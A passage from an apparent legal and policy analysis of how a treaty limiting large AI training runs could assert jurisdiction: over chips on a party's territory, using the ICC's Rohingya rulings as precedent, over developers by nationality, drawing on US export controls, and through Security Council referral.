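How easily parties could spot a covered run depends on the threshold. At the speed MIRI assumes in its estimate for 16 H100s, a developer would need about 58,000 H100s to finish the invented run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. With hardware as efficient as that in Colossus 2, the cluster would draw about 49 megawatts, close to the 50 to 100 megawatts at which the Federation of American Scientists considers a data centre easy to recognise from above. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same 100 days would need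 only about 116 H100s and 0.1 megawatts, and the cluster would fit in an ordinary office building. The argument from visibility therefore supports a treaty with a high threshold but gives little support to MIRI's cap, which parties could enforce only by tracking chips.

Scher and Thiergart would in any case rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if this trend continues, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are less pessimistic about the frontier. Spreading a run over more sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and they expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead. On that view,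 the biggest runs will stay fairly easy to detect for some time, even if smaller ones do not.

### The precedent in the Rome Statute

The best-known treaty rule of this kind is Article 12(2)(a) of the Rome Statute, which gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction over "conduct" on a party's territory, whatever the nationality of the accused. The court can therefore try a citizen of a state that never joined it for a crime committed on a party's territory.

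The usual justification is that the party delegates only power it already has. Any state may prosecute foreigners for crimes on its territory, and a state that joins the court lets the court use that power. C could likewise prosecute A's company in its own courts for an illegal training run, so it could let an international inspectorate bring the case instead, and A could not veto this.

This reasoning is straightforward when all the conduct takes place in C. The court had to decide how far it extends when only part of the conduct takes place on a party's territory.

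### The Bangladesh and Myanmar rulings

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a crackdown in Rakhine State, and more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh. Bangladesh is a party to the Rome Statute, but Myanmar is not. The alleged violence took place in Myanmar and the suspects were presumably its own nationals, so the International Criminal Court at first appeared to have no jurisdiction.

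In April 2018 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked the judges whether the border crossing affected the court's jurisdiction. She argued that deportation, unlike other forced displacement, requires the victims to cross into another country, and that this part of the crime took place in Bangladesh.

The ICC's *Decision on the "Prosecution's Request for a Ruling on Jurisdiction"*, reached by a majority of the judges on 6 September 2018, treats deportation and forcible transfer within a country as separate crimes. It identifies crossing a border as a legal element of deportation. Under its test, the court has jurisdiction if "at least one element of a crime", or part of a crime, takes place on a party's territory.

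The majority gave three reasons. First, many national laws already work this way. China's criminal code, for example, treats a crime as committed in China if either the act or its consequence occurs there. Second, the drafters of the Rome Statute meant the court to have jurisdiction where its parties would have it. Third, deportation crosses borders by nature, yet the drafters did not limit the crime to deportation from one party to another. The judges added that the same reasoning might also cover persecution and the alleged refusal to let the Rohingya return. Vagias, in *Case No. ICC-RoC46(3)-01/18*, reads this as a strong hint that the prosecutor should consider those crimes too.

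Judge Marc Perrin de Brichambaut dissented in part, but according to the ICC's (2018) summary he objected only to the procedure, so his dissent is not authority against the territorial test. He thought that none of the provisions the majority relied on allowed a ruling at such an early stage, and that the decision amounted to an advisory opinion, which the court has no power to give. In his view, the prosecutor should have waited and asked for permission to open an investigation.

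Myanmar objected to the proceeding. Its embassy in Belgium refused to accept the court's papers, and the government let a deadline for written comments pass. In a public statement in April 2018, it argued that "no treaty can be imposed on a country that has not ratified it", and in August it accused the prosecutor of trying to "circumvent the spirit of article 34" of the Vienna Convention. The day after the ruling, Myanmar rejected the decision as legally dubious. JusticeInfo's *Myanmar rejects ICC decision over Rohingya crisis* reports that the government also said it had no obligation to respect the ruling.

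Three other judges reached the same result by a slightly different route when they authorised an investigation at the prosecutor's request on 14 November 2019. The ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 15 of the Rome Statute* (2019) interprets "conduct" as the physical side of a crime, including its consequences where the crime requires them, so a killing includes the victim's death. At least part of that conduct must take place on a party's territory.

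The 2019 judges also pointed out that the Rome Statute covers war crimes committed in wars between states. If every part of a crime had to happen on a party's soil, the court could not try crimes committed partly in a non-party during such a war. The parties had written such a restriction only for aggression, so the judges presumed that states had otherwise given the court all the territorial jurisdiction that international law allows them.

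The rulings gave the court jurisdiction but no access to Myanmar. Investigators could interview refugees in Bangladesh but could not work in Rakhine State without Myanmar's permission. In November 2024 the prosecutor applied for an arrest warrant against Min Aung Hlaing, then head of Myanmar's military government, but the court has no police force to arrest him there.

### When a run is split between countries

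Developers already train single models at several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains the simplest method. At each step, the developer divides a batch of training data between data centres. Each centre calculates how the model should change, and the centres combine their results before updating the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta went from 16,000 chips in one building for Llama 3 to more than 100,000 in several buildings for Llama 4. Meta now plans for training across regions that may be over 200 kilometres apart, because no single place can supply enough power. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google also used more than one data centre each to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5.

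Extending a training run across a national border is a smaller step than it may sound. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that joins the company's American "Fairwater" sites into one system, and its *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* announces large sites in Norway and Britain. Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie speaks of combining data centres "around the world" for training, in remarks collected in Lockwood's *multicluster training*. None of this confirms that a frontier run has crossed borders, but smaller runs have. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips on several continents. By the standard estimate, that run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to need an inspector's approval under the MIRI draft.

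Suppose C is a party, D is not, and the treaty makes it an offence to train a model above the threshold. Under either ICC ruling, C has a strong claim to jurisdiction over the hypothetical run, since three fifths of the computing takes place in C.

However, C cannot stop the run without D's help, though it can delay the run and punish the company. With the method that Epoch AI describes, D's data centre could hold a complete copy of the model. If C cut the power on the first day, D's chips could still finish the training in two and a half times the planned period.

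### Any part, the largest share or the whole run

Drafters have three obvious ways to decide when a split run falls under the treaty. They could cover it if any part of the computing happens on a party's territory, if the state that hosts the largest share is a party, or only if the whole run happens on parties' territory. The table applies each rule to the invented run, which splits 60:40, and to a run that splits 70:30.

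| Which states are parties | Any part | Largest share | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C, with 60% or 70% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only D, with 40% or 30% | Yes | No | No |
| Both C and D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two splits give the same answers, but the company could change the answer more easily for the invented run. If only C is a party, the company could escape a largest-share rule by shifting a little over 10% of the invented run from C to D, compared with a little over 20% of the 70:30 run. A rule that required two thirds of the computing to be on a party's territory would cover the 70:30 run but not the invented one.

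The largest-share rule can also exclude a run that takes place mostly on parties' territory. If a non-party hosts 40% of the computing and two parties host 30% each, the treaty does not apply. Drafters could fix that by adding the parties' shares together. A harder problem is that nobody knows the final shares until the run is over. Microsoft, for example, built its network partly to move work between sites as capacity becomes free. A regulator would have to rely on the company's plan and decide what happens if the plan changes.

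A whole-run rule is the easiest for outsiders to accept, but it is also the easiest to evade, because a company could place 1% of the computing in a non-party. If the treaty were worded to cover only runs that take place entirely on a single party's territory, the invented run would escape even if C and D were both parties.

The any-part rule is closest to the ICC rulings and leaves the fewest gaps, but it is too broad. A state with 1% of a run would gain a claim over the other 99%, and several parties might give the company conflicting orders. The *Restatement*'s phrase "in substantial part" suggests a minimum share, perhaps a tenth. A sensible treaty could cover any run that takes place in substantial part on a party's territory, and let the party with the largest share take the lead.

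None of these rules settles which computing counts towards the threshold. If each party counted only the FLOP on its own soil, a threshold of 4 × 10^26 would miss the hypothetical run, even though C and D were both parties and the total was 5 × 10^26. The treaty has to count the whole run, wherever it takes place. C cannot inspect D's chips, but it can require the company to declare the run's total FLOP as a condition of using chips in C, and punish the company if the declaration is false.

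### Renting, storing and directing

A company can have a hand in a training run without owning a building or employing anyone in the country. Whether that amounts to conduct on the territory depends partly on which theory of territorial jurisdiction the drafters adopt. The ICC judges listed five in 2019. Applied to a run that an engineer starts from an office in A on rented chips in C, they lead to different states:

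- Objective territoriality covers acts that begin abroad and end on the state's territory, so it points to C.
- Subjective territoriality covers acts that begin on the territory and end abroad, so it points to A.
- Ubiquity covers an act if any part of it takes place on the territory, so A and C both qualify.
- The constitutive element theory requires one legal element of the offence on the territory, so the answer depends on how the treaty defines the offence.
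- The effects doctrine covers acts abroad with effects on the territory, so any state that the finished model harms could have a claim.

The judges found a sufficient link with Bangladesh under objective territoriality, ubiquity and the constitutive element theory. They did not need the effects doctrine, and a training treaty should avoid it for the reasons in the first section.

This rule easily covers training on rented chips, because the chips run in C and the data centre operator's staff maintain them there, whoever pays. A treaty that exempted tenants would miss much of the training done by foreign companies, including Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The treaty should place duties on both the tenant and the operator, because C can always find the operator.

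Storing weights in a state is a weak basis for jurisdiction over the training run. A backup copy on a disk in C contributes no computation, so it is hard to count as part of the act of training under the 2019 test. States could ban possession of the model separately, as Miotti's draft does. If storage alone brought a run under the treaty, a company could trigger the jurisdiction of a dozen states by making routine backups.

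Remote direction is a better candidate, since choosing the data, launching the run and correcting its faults are all things people do in a particular place. But it would extend the trigger to runs on chips outside a party's territory. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could claim a run on American chips because someone in London helped to direct it. Some drafters may want that result. For those who want a rule about chips, the treaty should refer to computation by chips on a party's territory rather than the broader word "conduct".

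### Where the comparison with a crime fails

The crimes in the Rome Statute are wrong everywhere. Myanmar denied that it had deported anyone, but it did not argue that deportation was lawful on its side of the border. D could argue that the training was lawful on its side, because it never accepted the cap and its law may encourage large runs. When C punishes a company for the whole run, it is partly punishing work that was legal where it took place, so D's complaint under Article 34 would be more persuasive than Myanmar's was.

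A border crossing is also part of the definition of deportation, whereas a training run crosses a border only because its developer found power or chips on both sides. This weakens the comparison, but the judges' other reasons still apply to any crime that takes place partly on a party's territory. Another difference is that a cap limits a total, so no single operation in C is illegal. There is an offence only if the total, including the operations in D, exceeds the cap.

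Drafters can avoid most of this trouble by changing the offence so that each party forbids anyone to supply or use chips on its territory for a training run whose *total* exceeds the threshold. The forbidden act would then take place entirely in C, and D's share of the run would be a fact that helps to prove it. C would not claim to govern D's data centre. The remedy would be narrower, because C could close its own site and fine the companies involved but could not declare the rest of the run illegal.

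### At sea and in orbit

A rule based on territory must also deal with places that belong to no state. Article 12(2)(a) of the Rome Statute partly does this by treating a crime on board a ship or aircraft as falling under the state of registration. In 2010 Israeli forces boarded a flotilla bound for Gaza, and ten people died as a result of the raid on one ship, which was registered in Comoros. Israel is not a party to the statute, but Comoros is, so the court had jurisdiction. The prosecutor declined to investigate because she did not think the case was grave enough.

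The law of the sea follows a similar pattern. On the high seas, only the flag state has jurisdiction over a ship, with few exceptions. Within 12 nautical miles of the shore the coastal state has sovereignty, and out to 200 nautical miles it has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and platforms built for economic purposes. A floating data centre would usually have to be more than 200 nautical miles out to avoid the nearest coastal state's jurisdiction. Beyond that distance its owner could choose the flag, and registries such as Panama's and Liberia's accept foreign-owned ships. If one flag state joined the treaty, the owner could switch to another.

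Satellite owners have less choice of jurisdiction. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. The United States and China are both parties to the treaty. A later convention allows only a "launching state" to register the object, meaning a state that launches it, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch, so an owner cannot re-register a satellite with whichever government is willing. The registering state cannot easily send an inspector to a satellite, but it can refuse a launch licence and give orders to the operator on the ground.

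The Rome Statute mentions only ships and aircraft, so a treaty that copied its wording would not cover training runs in orbit. A training treaty should extend "territory" to ships, aircraft, platforms and space objects under a party's jurisdiction.

The gap is not urgent. The five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI listed in November 2026 are all in the United States. Chinese companies have placed data centres on the seabed near Hainan and Shanghai, but these are close to shore and under Chinese jurisdiction. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. At the speed used in MIRI's estimate, that chip would need about 30 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Google planned to launch two prototype satellites in early 2027. SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million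 data-centre satellites. The United States will be the state of registry for any that it launches.

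## Position three: cover a party's companies and citizens wherever they train

A rule about data centres covers a training run only if a party hosts the chips, and a developer can often rent chips somewhere else. Under a developer-nationality trigger, each party restrains its own companies, and perhaps its citizens, wherever they train.

The best argument for this position is that a home state keeps power over a company long after a rental contract ends. It can withdraw the company's licence to do business and seize its assets, and the managers who order training runs mostly live there. If B were the only party in the invented example, it could still make the parent hand over the training plan and punish the group at home, wherever the chips were next month. B's ban would also apply to all 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so nobody would have to decide whether 60% of a run is enough.

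The trigger does not help when a home state refuses to join. If A and B both stay out, the treaty covers at most some engineers from E. For American and Chinese developers, position three can therefore add to position one but cannot replace it. Position three would define the two governments' obligations to each other once both had ratified, which the MIRI draft leaves vague. The other parties would also need a way to check what B's company does in C, because B may be slow to find fault with its own company.

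### Treaties that follow nationals abroad

Article 12(2)(b) of the Rome Statute gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction when the accused is a national of a party, wherever the crime took place. Iraq never joined the court but Britain did, so the prosecutor could examine allegations that British soldiers had abused detainees in Iraq. She closed the examination in December 2020 without opening an investigation, because she could not show that the British authorities had shielded anyone from justice. The court cannot try companies, so a training treaty that copied the article could cover a director who was a national of a party, but not the developer.

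The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on its parties to punish violations. Under Article VII, each party must pass a law that binds people and companies on its territory and in any other place under its jurisdiction. It must not permit banned activity in any place under its control. It must also extend its criminal law to banned activity anywhere in the world by "natural persons" who hold its nationality, a duty that does not cover companies. If a company registered in a party state made nerve gas in a non-party state, the convention would require the company's home state to be able to prosecute its own citizens on the staff, but would not require it to punish the company. Some parties went further than the convention requires. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 applies abroad to British nationals and to companies incorporated in the United Kingdom.

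The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no nationality clause. Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". The article does not distinguish between people and companies, which helps, but how it applies abroad is uncertain. "Control" most naturally describes a place, such as a military base or occupied land. A lawyer could argue that a state also controls a foreign laboratory through the parent company at home, though few governments would accept that without clearer wording. At later review conferences the parties urged one another, without creating a duty, to cover acts abroad by people and companies of their nationality where their constitutions allow it.

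For companies, drafters could borrow from the UN's 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism, which nearly every state has joined. Article 5 requires each party to make companies located on its territory or organised under its law liable when one of their managers commits the offence in that role. The liability can be criminal, civil or administrative, so the clause also suits countries whose law does not recognise crimes by companies.

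| Treaty | Who acts against the offender | People abroad | Companies abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, Article 12(2)(b) | The court | Nationals of a party | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | The party | Nationals of the party | Only in places under the party's jurisdiction or control |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | The party | Only under its jurisdiction or control | Only under its jurisdiction or control |
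| Terrorist financing convention, Article 5 (companies) and Article 7 (people) | The party | Nationals of the party | Companies organised under its law |

A training treaty needs a clause on companies more than the weapons conventions did, because a chemist can make a small amount of poison alone, while training a frontier model requires a company to pay for the chips.

### Which state does a company belong to?

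A company's nationality is harder to establish than a person's. People usually have one nationality, which a passport can prove. A company's founders, offices, owners and managers are often in different countries, and international law has no single test for which of these determines its nationality.

The leading case is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970. The company supplied electricity in Spain, but its founders had incorporated it in Toronto in 1911, and Belgium said Belgians owned most of its shares. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium later sued Spain over the shareholders' losses. The judges rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. They held that the right to bring a claim on the company's behalf belonged to Canada, because the company was incorporated under Canadian law and had its registered office there.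 They also noted that it had kept its accounts and held board meetings in Canada for many years. They feared that letting every shareholder's government bring a claim would cause confusion, since shares change hands frequently.

That judgment is about diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up a claim for one of its nationals. It does not settle which state may regulate a company, and the parties to a treaty can agree on any definition they like. Even for diplomatic protection, the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules of international law, softened the test in 2006. Under its draft articles, a company takes the nationality of the state where its management and financial control are both located if it does no substantial business where it is registered and nationals of other states control it.

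To apply the tests to the invented run, suppose the company's board meets at its registered office in A, while its chief executive and the managers who approve large runs work in B. The parent in B owns 60% of the company's shares.

| Test | What it looks at | State in the invented run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | The law that created the company | A | Founders can choose almost any country |
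| Seat | The registered office or, in some legal systems, the place of real management | A or B | Countries disagree on what it means |
| Headquarters | Where senior managers run the business | B | Managers can spread out or move |
| Majority ownership | Who holds more than half the shares | B | Many companies have no majority owner |
| Effective control | Who can actually direct the company | B | Outsiders find it hard to prove |

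Incorporation is the easiest test to apply, because anyone can look it up in a register, but it can produce odd results for AI. Alibaba develops its models in China, but its listed parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. A treaty that relied on incorporation alone would need the Cayman Islands, a British overseas territory, to restrain one of China's largest developers.

A test based on majority ownership can miss a company that its parent still controls. If the parent in B sold shares until it held 40%, the company would have no majority owner, though the parent might still appoint the chief executive and pay for the chips. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left Microsoft with about 27% of the company and OpenAI's own nonprofit foundation with about 26%, but the foundation appoints the board. A test of effective control handles such cases better than a share count, but a regulator would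 have to read contracts and voting agreements that the companies may not want to show.

None of the five tests points to E, which has authority only over its engineers.

The most workable definition would use more than one test. A treaty could treat a developer as a party's company if it is incorporated there, has its headquarters there, or has an ultimate parent there. Both A and B would then have a duty to stop the hypothetical run, and the company would have to move its registration, headquarters and parent to escape. The drawback is overlapping jurisdiction, which caused a serious quarrel between allies in 1982.

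### The pipeline dispute

Western European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American exports of the equipment. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, or that made equipment under licence from American firms.

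The European Community protested that this broke international law. It relied on *Barcelona Traction* to argue that a company with its registration and office in Europe was European, whoever owned it. It also rejected the American claim over licensed equipment, on the grounds that goods and technology have no nationality. France ordered Dresser-France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain forbade several companies to obey the American ban. The United States then cut Dresser-France off from American exports.

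A Dutch subsidiary called Sensor Nederland was in the same position. It had agreed to supply 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union, but it refused to deliver them because of the ban. In September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered it to deliver, holding that Sensor was a Dutch company despite its American ownership. Reagan lifted the ban that November.

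If A and B both ratify a training treaty, most of this problem goes away. A has agreed in advance that B may restrain a subsidiary registered in A, so it cannot object when B does. The case is harder if only B joins, because A could then order its company to carry on training, just as France ordered the compressors to be shipped.

B could reduce the conflict with A by putting the duty on the parent company. American sanctions on Iran have done this since 2012. If a foreign subsidiary makes a forbidden deal, the penalty falls on the American parent. The regulations treat a subsidiary as American-controlled if an American person or company holds at least half its shares by vote or value, holds a majority of its board seats, or otherwise controls its actions, policies or personnel decisions. In the hypothetical run, B would fine the parent at home and never issue an order to the company in A.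 A might still object, since the practical effect on its company is much the same, but B would be exercising authority only over its own national.

Where both states are parties, they also need to know which of them acts first. The global minimum tax on large companies, which more than 130 governments backed in 2021, faced a similar overlap. Its rules define the ultimate parent, broadly, as the company at the top of the group that must include the others in its consolidated accounts. The ultimate parent's state has the first right to apply the main top-up tax, and states further down the chain can apply it if that state does not. A training treaty could follow the same principle by giving B the first right to act and letting A act if B does not.

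### From chip sales to remote access

The United States has built a detailed nationality test for AI computing, though for a different purpose. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Those controls depended mainly on where the chips were going. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a test based on whether the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a group of countries under an American arms embargo that includes China, Russia and Iran. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the test was meant to prevent companies from those countries from buying the chips through foreign subsidiaries and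 branches.

In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the part of the 2023 test that covers the most powerful chips into a worldwide licensing system called the AI Diffusion Rule. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system, and exporters asked whether the 2023 test had lapsed as well. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that an exporter still needed a licence to supply a company with a Chinese ultimate parent, even if the company itself was outside China.

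BIS had once advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its controls, because the provider does not send the customer any hardware, software or technology. Chinese developers could therefore still rent chips abroad that they could not buy. In January 2026, BIS began requiring applicants for certain chip licences to list any remote users who were located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there (Federal Register, 2026). This requirement did not yet limit renting.

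BIS set the limit in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in the restricted countries. The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, and it covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country (National Law Review, 2026). The licence requirement also applies to chips already in place, so an operator in Malaysia needs American permission to start renting its chips to a Chinese company at the covered scale.

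### How the rule would treat the invented run

If B is China, the parent's headquarters is enough to bring the company under the rule, regardless of its registration in A or where the chips are, provided that C and D are not the United States. If A were the restricted country and B were not, the company would fall outside the basic test, because its managers run it from B and the rule does not count registration.

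The size test uses "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing power. The rule applies above 12 million units, equivalent to 758 H100s according to another analysis in the National Law Review (2026). The invented run uses about 58,000. The sites in C and D would count together, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres" that share work as a unified whole, whether linked physically or digitally. This makes it better drafted for split runs than any of the territorial rules.

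However, the American threshold measures the capacity a customer can use, not the size of a training run. At the speed MIRI assumes, 758 H100s would need about 21 years for the invented run but 15 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. A company that stayed just below the limit for 100 days could perform about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times MIRI's cap. The threshold would thus be strict enough for a treaty aimed at the largest runs but far too loose for MIRI's. A treaty that counts FLOP would also need to limit how long customers can rent the chips or record what the chips had done.

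The licence requirement also covers intermediaries. It extends to a customer with no presence in a restricted country if that customer trains or supplies models for someone who is there (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Without that provision, the company could have hired an independent contractor in C to train the model and deliver the weights.

Sellers and data centres do most of the daily work. A chip seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt. A treaty could sensibly deal with secrecy in the same way, since companies are better placed than inspectors to demand ownership records from their own customers.

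It is less clear how much foreign ownership matters. The licence requirement depends on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, while the checks cover ownership and control more generally. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) infers that BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement more broadly, as covering any company that restricted persons own or control. The two accounts could differ on whether the requirement covers a company that is 30% Chinese-owned. A separate American rule of September 2025, since suspended, used a simpler test, extending two export blacklists to any company in which listed companies held at least 50%.

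### What a treaty can borrow from it

The rule has two features that make it weaker evidence for position three than it first appears.

The remote-access limit restrains other countries' developers but does not stop American companies from training models of any size abroad. BIS also exempts American companies from its new licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. A developer-nationality treaty would instead ask governments to restrain their own companies first. The BIS rule shows that officials can write a usable ultimate-parent test, but not that Washington would apply one to restrain American developers.

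It also depends on control of the chips. BIS can impose obligations on a data centre in Malaysia whose owner and customers may have no American connection, because American export law applies to certain chips anywhere in the world, including foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. This is close to the claim over technology that the Europeans rejected in 1982. Very few states could do the same, because most lack comparable control over the chip supply chain. France or Brazil could adopt the same definition of a Chinese company but would have no means of making a Malaysian data centre identify its customers.

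Because the rule depends on exports, it also has a gap. The second National Law Review analysis notes that the text does not cover a Chinese company renting chips in an American data centre, since those chips have not left the country. If C were the United States, the company could use any number of chips in C without a licence under this rule. A treaty based on who the developer is would have no reason to exclude this case.

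The rule's legal basis is uncertain even in American law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill amid a perceived gap in the agency's authority. The bill has not become law. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule had always covered chips for a data centre where a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than half the computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such statements about past deployments contestable. A government that ratified a training treaty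 with similar doubts about its own powers would risk breaching the treaty.

There is no record of enforcement yet. Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, ending in February 2027, to obtain a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision when the period ends.

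### Forbidding citizens to work on a run

Since a state may regulate its nationals abroad, E could make it a crime for them to work on the invented run, even if A, B, C and D are all outside the treaty. Under the *Restatement*, a state generally should not forbid its nationals to do something abroad that the local law requires. This limit will seldom protect an engineer, because no country is likely to require people to train large models.

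The United States has already used this power in the chip industry. The October 2022 controls restricted what "US persons" could do for certain Chinese chip factories. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone in the United States. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) notes that the restrictions applied anywhere in the world, even when no product subject to American export controls was involved. The Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

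BIS later narrowed these controls. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) quotes the agency's aim of not "unduly undermining" Americans' ability to work for companies from the United States and its close allies. What an employee may do therefore depends partly on the employer's nationality. A training treaty would need a similar exception, or citizens of a party could not work on a run that another party had lawfully licensed.

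A BIS (2025) policy statement sets out when an American might need a licence to help train an AI model. It covers any support, contract, service or employment that may assist training for a company headquartered in China or another restricted country, but only if the person knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The policy does not cover an American who helps a Chinese company train an ordinary commercial chatbot, however large the model.

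A treaty would apply based on the size of the training run rather than the purpose of the model. Size is easier to define but not always easier for an employee to know. An engineer who cleans data or repairs network faults may have no idea whether the run will use 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. It would be unfair to punish such people regardless, but if the law required proof that they knew the total, the company could avoid telling them.

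The larger obstacle is that the suspect and the evidence are abroad, and staff might do much of the work remotely from another country. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both states, and it will not be a crime in C if C has stayed outside the treaty. People can also change their nationality, although they remain liable for earlier offences.

One American case shows how long this can take. In 2017 a grand jury indicted Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot, on charges of training Chinese military pilots without a licence in South Africa several years earlier. He was living in China at the time. Australian police arrested him at the United States' request in October 2022, after he had moved back to Australia. By then he was an Australian citizen and no longer an American one. He denies the charges, and his lawyers have argued that the alleged conduct was not a crime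 in Australia when it took place.

Parties could agree to prosecute or extradite any suspect they find on their territory, as the terrorist financing convention requires. A director who ordered an illegal run would then have to stay out of every member state, which is a burden for someone who runs an international business. The threat would matter much less to a junior engineer with no plans to travel, and a company can usually replace that engineer. If drafters include citizens at all, the offence should focus on the people who authorise, fund or direct a run, since they can hardly claim not to know how large it is.

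## Position four: let the Security Council bring in states that refuse

If none of the five states in the invented example joins the treaty, the parties have no jurisdiction over the training run through its chips, its company or its engineers. In principle, the UN Security Council could still stop it. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every member state agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 that duty prevails over the state's other treaties. States consent to this when they join the UN, so the Council can bind them without asking for further consent, despite the rule that treaties don't bind outsiders.

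The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. It must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as trade bans and asset freezes (Article 41), or authorise force (Article 42). Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by a New York research group that follows the Council, describes Article 39 determinations as political rather than strictly legal. In 2014 the Council treated the Ebola outbreak in Africa as a threat to the peace. Applying Article 39 to a training run that might produce a dangerous model would be new, but such a run is no further removed from armed conflict than a disease outbreak.

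The Council can also order inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War it required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let UN inspectors look for them. Iraq formally accepted these terms, though only after a military defeat.

Speed is another advantage. In 2011 the Council referred the situation in Libya to the International Criminal Court 11 days after the violence began. The Council would have time to pass a resolution during a training run of a few months, but states could seldom negotiate and ratify a treaty in that time.

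### How a referral works

The Council's power to refer a situation to the International Criminal Court comes from Article 13(b) of the Rome Statute. In a commentary on the statute, the Case Matrix Network describes referral as the only way the court can pierce state sovereignty. It works in five steps:

1. At least nine of the Council's 15 members vote for a resolution under Chapter VII, and none of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) votes against it. An abstention does not block it.
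2. The resolution refers a situation, usually defined by a place and a starting date, rather than a named suspect.
3. The prosecutor decides whether there is a reasonable basis to investigate. *Part 2 Jurisdiction, Admissibility, and Applicable Law*, a commentary on the statute, notes that the prosecutor has no obligation to proceed. The Council can ask the judges to review a refusal.
4. The court may then investigate without any state's consent, though a state can still keep a case by genuinely prosecuting it.
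5. If a state fails to cooperate, the judges can report this to the Council, which decides what to do.

The existing court could not use this procedure against an AI developer, because training a model is not a crime under the Rome Statute. A training treaty would need its own clause on referrals and its own body to receive them. The Council might then refer "training above the threshold in D since 1 January" to the treaty's inspectorate. It would also have to order D to let the inspectors in.

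Article 16, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, also lets the Council delay cases. If the Council asks the court to hold off in a Chapter VII resolution, no investigation or prosecution may begin or continue for 12 months, and the Council can renew the request. A permanent member can block a referral with its veto, but vetoing a deferral lets the case continue. No permanent member can by itself stop a case that the court already has through territory or nationality, because a deferral needs nine votes and no veto from the other four. In November 2013 African states sought a deferral for Kenya's president and deputy president. Seven Council members voted for it and eight abstained, so it failed without a veto.

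If a training treaty copied both articles, the United States could veto any Security Council referral of an American company. To suspend a case that a party had brought on the basis of its own territorial jurisdiction, the United States would need eight other Council members to vote with it and no other permanent member to veto.

### Darfur, Libya and Syria

The Council has voted on three referrals to the court.

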